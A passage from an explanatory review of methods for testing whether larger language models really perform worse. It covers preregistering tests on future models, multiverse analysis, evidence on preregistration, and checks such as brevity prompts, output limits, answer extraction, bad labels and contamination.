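| Hacks among valid results | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Failures expected if successive models were unrelated | 88% | 76% |
| Failures in the confirmatory test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

In the confirmatory test, six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. Because there were only seven cases, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is wide, from 49% to 97%. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 shortly before the registration, and the plan did not list it among the pilot models. Using GPT 5.3 as the previous model does not change the conclusion, because all five configurations that had worked on it also failed on Grok 4.20.

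At least 60% of hacks still failed when the imaginary researcher chose more cleverly, by registering either the configuration with the highest score on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. With models from only one company, at least half failed, though these groups were small. Thomas and colleagues also resampled the diaries to create real effects of various sizes. Testing the next model detected these effects about as often as retesting the same model, so the protocol did not noticeably reduce power. The median wait would have been about ten days.

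Much of this success may come from chance findings failing to repeat. The thresholds are so low that a model picking a day at random for each of 100 diary pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, without any hacking. A result would have to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, and only 2 of the 184 diary results did. The failure rates in the table are no higher than they would be if success on one model were unrelated to success on the next. Removing lucky results is still useful, since that is the purpose of a replication, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the protocol stops a configuration with a real bias.

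One configuration suggests that it may not. The prompt with worked examples passed the threshold on the diaries for seven of the eight models with valid results, from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT 5.5. This looks more like a bias that many models share than luck. Using a new model also doesn't correct for an unusual sample of questions, since every model judged the same 100 pairs. A researcher could also secretly register several plans. If five independent plans each had a 26% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 78% of the time. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public.

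Preregistration protects against selective reporting by committing researchers to one configuration before the model exists. Waiting for a better model isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, and a researcher who was free to search could have found it.

To apply this to a reversal, the researcher would preregister a test on the next model *family*, because a decline needs at least two sizes. The rule might specify the next five families with public weights and at least three sizes each, and compare the largest model in each family with the smallest. As with existing families, five declines out of five would give p = 0.03 if the families were independent. The researcher would need public parameter counts, which companies often withhold for their best models, and new questions, since developers might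 have trained the new models on the old questions.

Testing future models is a strong check on whether a decline is general, but it can't settle a claim about an existing model or recipe, because the developers of the next model family may have fixed the problem or used different data.

### Alternatives to preregistration

A researcher can set some tasks aside before looking at any scores, then use them to test ideas that come from the other tasks. For example, after searching 100 tasks, a researcher who suspects that larger models do worse when a prompt contains a misleading pattern can check this on held-out tasks with misleading patterns. The method needs no public plan if someone else keeps the held-out answers secret, as the organizers of many machine learning competitions do. But both sets of tasks are tested on the same models, so an unlucky training run can produce a decline in both.

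In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every reasonable version of the analysis and reports them all. Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend this in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* because even a preregistered result depends on one set of choices. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate toward it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions. Some showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and some showed more than people typically do. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and called the result robust.

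Testing for a reversal with three prompts, two metrics, two checkpoint rules and two exclusion rules gives 24 versions of the analysis. A decline in all 24 would show that the result doesn't depend much on these choices, but it would not count as 24 replications, because every version uses the same training runs and questions. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can also choose which versions to include. Vaccaro would address this by registering the full list in advance, along with a rule for combining the results.

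Researchers can release all scores and individual answers without having planned ahead, and doing so lets others change the analysis. The counts from Saxena and colleagues, for example, made it possible to apply stricter corrections to their 10,434 comparisons. Releasing only the final code is much less useful because, as Vaccaro notes, it lets others repeat the analysis that worked but doesn't reveal the ones the researcher abandoned. Even a complete release of answers can omit a model or benchmark that the researcher dropped early. For a broad search, releasing everything is probably more valuable than preregistration, because the researcher doesn't yet have a precise prediction to register. Preregistration is better for the follow-up, since it establishes which result was meant to be the test.

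### Evidence that preregistration improves reliability

Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and it is mixed. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not. If preregistration prevented p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer positive results, but the proportions were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Effect sizes did not differ significantly either, although Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistered studies find smaller effects and more null results.

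The registered studies were better planned. More of them included a statistical power calculation (55%, compared with 23% of the others), and their median sample was larger (216, compared with 116). Preregistration may not have caused these differences, since careful researchers may be more likely to register. But researchers are often asked for a power calculation when they register, which in a study of model size would mean working out how many seeds they need.

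Registered reports show a larger difference. Van den Akker and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which 44% of registered reports had a positive result, against 96% of ordinary papers. Part of that gap probably comes from journals agreeing to publish null results, and researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they doubt. The format does not seem to lower quality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less creative.

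Parapsychology offers an unusual test of preregistration, because if telepathy and similar powers don't exist, nearly every significant result is a false positive. In the 1970s, a journal in that field began reviewing study plans before the experiments were run. Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration* that these early registered reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles, as one would expect if the practice prevents false positives.

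Preregistration may not make readers trust a finding more. In *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) asked 209 academics to judge research findings and got ambiguous evidence on whether preregistration increased their trust.

Complete reporting can show how often predictions about scaling fail. For *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the researchers wrote down ten hypotheses, several of them about emergence and model size, before scoring the data. The data supported two, partly supported one and contradicted six. The researchers postponed the other. They kept the list themselves instead of using an outside registry, so readers have to trust its dates. They also registered 11 predictions about models they had not yet collected data on, and promised to report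 every outcome.

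## Checking that a reliable decline is a loss of capability

A decline that recurs across new questions, new seeds and new model families is a real fall in performance. But it may not be a loss of capability, because a score counts only the correct answers that a model gives to a particular prompt and that the grader recognizes. A larger model could be able to solve a problem but reach its output limit before giving the answer, or it could give a correct answer that a faulty answer key marks as wrong. The table pairs each such explanation with a test.

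| Rival explanation | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misses correct answers | Have people grade the larger model's failures | People find few correct answers among them |
| The prompt happens to suit the smaller model | Try several wordings on both models | The decline is about as large with every wording |
| The larger model favors certain option positions | Reverse or rotate the options | The decline is about as large in every order |
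| A token limit cuts answers off | Raise the limit until nearly all answers finish | The decline remains |
| Long answers introduce mistakes | Limit the length but keep the answer format fixed | Short answers help no more than a neutral rewording |
| The answer key is wrong | Relabel questions without knowing which model was right | The decline remains after removing bad questions |
| The smaller model saw the test in training | Write new questions | The decline is about as large on the new questions |
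| The models differ in more than size | Train both sizes with one recipe, or match their components | The decline appears between matched models |

### Short answers from large models

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that some declines come from models writing too much. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim then tested three small and four large models on those 115 problems, using three different prompts.

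| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The request for brevity cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. Hakim concludes that the large models had the ability all along and that ordinary prompts masked it. Hakim suggests that the models may have learned to write long answers from training on human feedback, because human raters tend to reward thorough answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) also says that chatbots answer vague requests at length because of a learned habit, not missing knowledge. But it found that answer length did not rise steadily with capability.

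The small models still led with brief answers. Their lead was smallest with the answer-only prompt, partly because their own accuracy fell by about 15 points. Hakim also reports that brevity completely reversed the order on GSM8K and on MMLU's science and math questions, but this result covers only 13 problems selected from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. The large models' new lead of 7.7 points on GSM8K equals one problem in 13, and their lead of 15.9 points on MMLU equals less than two problems in 11.

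### An effect size calculated on selected problems

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them. If s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' standard deviations, then

**d = (small models' average − large models' average) / √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2]**

Hakim reports a d of 1.34, above the conventional 0.8 threshold for a large effect, and takes it as a sign of a pronounced and reliable decline. But Hakim chose the 115 problems because the small models led by more than 5 points on each, then calculated d on those same problems.

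Selecting problems in this way produces a large d even if size has no effect. Suppose ten small models and ten large ones all have a 70% chance of solving any problem, independently of each other. On about 40% of the problems, more small models than large ones will succeed by luck alone. On those problems, the small models lead by an average of 20 points and d is 1.7, higher than the value Hakim reports.

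Chance would select far fewer than 40% of the problems on a real benchmark, because nearly all models solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest. Many of the 115 may well be real reversals, but we can't determine how many from d or from the p-values calculated on the same problems, all of which are below 0.001. The fact that all 115 gaps favor the small models is not extra evidence either, because Hakim selected the problems for that. A fairer method would use half the models of each size to choose the problems and the other half to calculate d.

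The selection also affects the experiment with short answers. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the ordinary prompt should reproduce the unlucky answers that got a problem selected. Any new prompt would change some of those answers, so the large models would regain some accuracy even if the prompt had nothing to do with length. To measure this effect, Hakim would have needed to test a neutral rewording that didn't ask for brevity. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though. The small models' scores on these problems were unusually high, so they should have fallen back too, but they lost only 3 points.

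Another reason Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound is that the large models in this experiment had a stronger tendency to overelaborate than large models in general. Their deficit with the ordinary prompt was 44.2 points instead of 28.4.

### Answer format and extraction

A model's score can fall because the grading program doesn't find the answer in the response. The 2023 study that reported GPT-4's collapse on prime numbers also reported that GPT-4 had got worse at writing code. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that the study checked only whether the whole response would run as a program. The newer version of GPT-4 added ordinary text around its code, so a response could fail even if the code was correct.

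Format may also explain much of Hakim's result. On the three multiple-choice tests, the ordinary prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:" and did not ask for a letter. The grading program marked a response wrong if it found no clear answer. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter and ONE sentence explanation", so it changed both the format and the length. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, even the ordinary prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No".

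| Benchmark | Selected problems | Lead of small models, ordinary prompt | Lead of small models, brief prompt | Large-model failures due to over-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 | 43% |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 | 41% |
| MMLU (science and math) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 | 52% |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 | 76% |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 82% |

The gap did not shrink on BoolQ, the only benchmark where the ordinary prompt already specified the format. The last column comes from Hakim's own reading of 100 failures by large models. The gap shrank least on the two benchmarks with the most over-reasoning, but short answers should have helped most there if long reasoning caused the errors. However, 100 failures across five benchmarks is a small sample. Hakim also explains the BoolQ result differently, arguing that its questions need longer reasoning to connect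 several sentences. Format is also a weaker explanation for GSM8K, where the brief prompt did not ask for a different kind of answer.

Hakim checked 200 random responses by hand and found that the program had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly. An error rate of 1.5% would mean about 690 mistakes in all 46,035 responses. The large models gave only a few hundred wrong answers on the 115 problems, and choosing problems that they failed tends to select for extraction mistakes. Checking those failures by hand would be more informative. Another good test would be a prompt that asks for a letter but sets no limit on length.

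### Prompt wording and option order

Saxena and colleagues tested prompt wording in a more balanced way. Their vision-language models had originally answered directly, so they asked both models in each of their 375 reported reversals to think step by step before answering. The smaller model kept a net advantage of at least five questions in 96 cases, the larger model gained a net advantage of at least five in 101, and neither model led by that much in the other 178. The smaller model's median advantage dropped from eight questions to zero.

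The larger models' accuracy rose by 5.2 points on average, while the smaller models' fell by 3.9, so retesting only the larger models would have missed more than 40% of the shift in the gap between them. Saxena and colleagues chose these cases because the smaller model did better than the larger one with the original prompt, so selection must also have contributed to the shift.

The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that they had previously got wrong and the smaller models had got right. This figure overstates the improvement, because guessing again would recover some of those questions. On MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, the larger models recovered 46.2%, while random guessing would have recovered about half. To measure the real gain, we would also have to count the questions that the larger models had answered correctly before and now got wrong.

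Reversals persisted most often on tests of perception, in 49% of cases on MME and 42% on BLINK, compared with 8% on the main test set of MMMU, which covers university subjects. Step-by-step reasoning may help a model work out an answer without helping it see what is in the picture, although Saxena and colleagues did not test this. The comparison is also useful only if the new prompt changes how the model answers. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, the InternVL models still answered with a single letter at least 98% of the time, so those results provide almost no evidence about the effect of reasoning.

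The strongest BLINK reversals survived changes in option order, but their size could depend heavily on it. When Saxena and colleagues swapped the two options on Jigsaw, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead over the 32-billion-parameter one fell from 30 questions to 9. The larger model's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 70.0%, and the smaller one's fell from 80.7% to 76.0%. A researcher who tried only one order could have reported either lead.

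These reruns also include scores well below chance. On Multi-view Reasoning, where the camera moved either left or right, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51.9% and the 32-billion one 24.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 133 questions, 24.1% is about six standard errors below chance. If its answers were readable, the larger model could tell the two directions apart but usually named the wrong one, and reversing every answer would have scored about 76%. This is a real and harmful failure, but it isn't a loss of the ability to detect motion. On Jigsaw, the larger models scored above 50% but below the smaller ones, which looks more like a loss of skill.

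### Response length

A limit on output length can make a longer answer count as a wrong one. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, limited Qwen models to 512 tokens on GSM8K, with and without written reasoning. Let F be the share of answers that finish within the limit. Then

**accuracy = F × accuracy of finished answers + (1 − F) × accuracy of cut-off answers**

When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning, it finished 37.4% of its answers and was cut off on the rest. It got 99.0% of the finished answers and 31.8% of the cut-off ones right, for an overall accuracy of 56.9%. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote longer reasoning, finished only 0.7% of its answers, and scored 18.4%. Without written reasoning, the two models scored 93.1% and 95.5%, respectively.

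Nie and colleagues describe the fall from 56.9% to 18.4% as inverse scaling, but the smaller model is from the Qwen3 generation and the larger one, with 27 billion parameters, is from Qwen3.5. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored slightly lower, at 15.5%. The fall may therefore come from the change in generation rather than the increase in size.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that an output limit could also reverse the order of two Llama models on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. With a limit of 512 tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters led one with 70 billion by 21.2% to 13.6%. With 1,024 tokens, the larger model was ahead. Both scores at 512 tokens are below the 25% expected from guessing because cut-off answers count as wrong, so the smaller model's lead is weak evidence that it knows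 more science.

The simplest check is to raise the limit on output length. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) raised one model's limit from 20,000 tokens to 100,000. In the main experiment, unusable outputs became much rarer and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on the usable outputs stayed about the same. If raising the limit would take too much compute, researchers can compare the models on questions that both finished, although these tend to be the easier ones. In Hakim's study, the limit was 512 tokens and the median answer from a large model was well below it, so cut-off answers probably explain only some of the failures.

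Long reasoning might introduce mistakes even when a model has enough tokens to finish. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated this possibility from the advantage of finishing sooner. They stopped a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after a fixed number of tokens and, if it had not finished, took the answer option it rated most probable. At 512 tokens, an instruction to reason concisely raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of questions that the model had finished and got right rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. When neither version had finished, the concise one was still 2.7 points more accurate. At 2,048 tokens the gain was only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so brevity clearly helped this model only under a tight limit.

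Extra length can also raise or lower a score, depending on what the test rewards. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that a longer image caption is more likely to name the right object, but also more likely to make an unsupported claim. It found that vision-language models gained no accuracy from extra length unless it was organized as reasoning, and that larger models benefited less from long reasoning.

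Hakim argues that verbosity harms large models in particular, because asking for brevity helped them and barely affected small ones. However, the large models shortened their answers by 60% and the small ones by only 15%. The small models' accuracy may have held steady only because they hardly changed what they wrote.

### Wrong labels

To look for faulty questions, Saxena and colleagues sampled 1,300 failures in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong. GPT-5.4 classified 2.6% of them as bad or ambiguous questions. Three of the researchers then judged 127 of the failures and, by majority vote, put 15.7% in that category. Because this sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 10% to 23%.

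When choosing the 127 questions, the researchers deliberately included more of those that an AI judge had already flagged, so the true share of bad questions among all the failures is probably below 15.7%. The bad questions were concentrated in MME and in tests of specialized knowledge, while nearly all the failures on BLINK looked genuine.

The more lopsided a reversal is, the less likely it is that bad questions explain it. Suppose only the smaller model is right on 14 questions and only the larger one is right on 9. If 15.7% of those successes by the smaller model came from bad questions, removing them would cut its lead from five to about three. In the strongest Jigsaw case the split is 45 to 9, and the same correction still leaves 38 to 9. Bad questions could also have lowered the smaller model's score, so a complete check would include questions that only the larger model got right.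 The BERT experiment showed the value of comparing labels in the two groups without knowing which group was which.

### Contamination and differences within a family

A model may have seen test questions and their answers during training. Larger models generally memorize more, so this contamination often hides a decline. It creates a false decline if the smaller model saw more of the test, which can happen if developers trained it later or on different data. Saxena and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination that varies with model size.

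Hakim looked for signs of memorization in the variety of the responses, the variation in their length and the kinds of errors. On three of the five benchmarks, no two models gave the same response to a problem. But a model can memorize that the answer is B and still word its explanation differently from other models, so varied responses are weak evidence against contamination. Questions written after the developers finished training both models are a much better check.

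In 104 of the 375 vision-language reversals, the two models differed in type of vision component as well as in size. In every such InternVL case, the larger model's vision component was about twenty times the size of the smaller model's. Saxena and colleagues found reversals in at least three families on 13 subtasks, and 10 of those still met that threshold when they compared only models with the same type of vision component. All three Gemma 3 models share one vision component, so it cannot be the cause of their reversals, but their training data and later tuning may still differ.

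The gap in Hakim's main comparison is even harder to attribute to size. Hakim reports eleven large models in an appendix, but the study's list has only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all of them Llama models. The small models come from many families, so the 28.4-point gap could partly reflect how Llama models respond to these prompts. The declines Hakim reports within the Llama and Qwen families are better evidence, but they come from the same selected problems. The largest Gemma and Mistral models have 9 billion and 24 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens at 70 billion.

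### When a better prompt reveals a capability

A prompt that restores performance is good evidence of a capability if it wouldn't help a model that lacked the capability. A request for a short answer passes this test because it contains no information about the problem. A worked example may not, because the model could learn the task from it. Step-by-step prompting lets a model do more computation before it answers, so success shows that the model can solve the problem with written reasoning, but not that it can solve it directly.

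By this standard, Hakim's experiment is decent evidence that the large models could still solve many of the problems. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, went from 41.5% to 67.2% when asked for brief answers. Selection inflates that gain, and the cause could be verbosity or answer format, but the score without that instruction probably understated what the model could do. If no prompt restores performance, that is weaker evidence of a lost capability, because researchers may not have tried the right prompt.

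The dispute over GPT-4 shows how hard it can be to distinguish a loss of capability from a change in behavior. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, another version of the 2023 study, tested GPT-4 on telling prime from composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. It attributes part of the decline to the newer version being less willing to reason step by step when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the newer version was less willing to do so, but found that the older version also guessed. They had deliberately chosen composite numbers with no factor below 30, and the older version might have scored 84% in the study because the numbers there were easier.

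Some people care more about ordinary performance than about hidden capability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who introduced the distinction, say it is little comfort to users that a capability still exists if they need a new prompt to reach it. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a developer says that when a model's behavior changes, "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving." Someone choosing between a smaller and a larger model should test both with the prompts, output limits and graders that the application will use. If the smaller one does better, it is the right choice for that application, even if the larger one could do better under other conditions.

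That argument is convincing about which model to use, but not about what happens as models grow. If a one-line instruction removes a decline, a developer has no reason to abandon a larger model because of it, provided the instruction works on new problems and users know when to add it. Hakim recommends asking for brevity only on problems prone to overthinking, but the study identified those problems by looking at which ones large models got wrong.

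Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider it legitimate to test either whether a model can answer within a token limit or whether it can answer given enough tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model with 20 billion parameters ranked first of four with a limit of 4,096 tokens. When they counted only the problems that all four models had finished, a model with 32 billion ranked first. A claim that larger models do worse should therefore include the prompt and the output limit. The decline should be called a loss of capability only if it persists across several reasonable prompts when both models have a clear answer format and enough tokens to finish.
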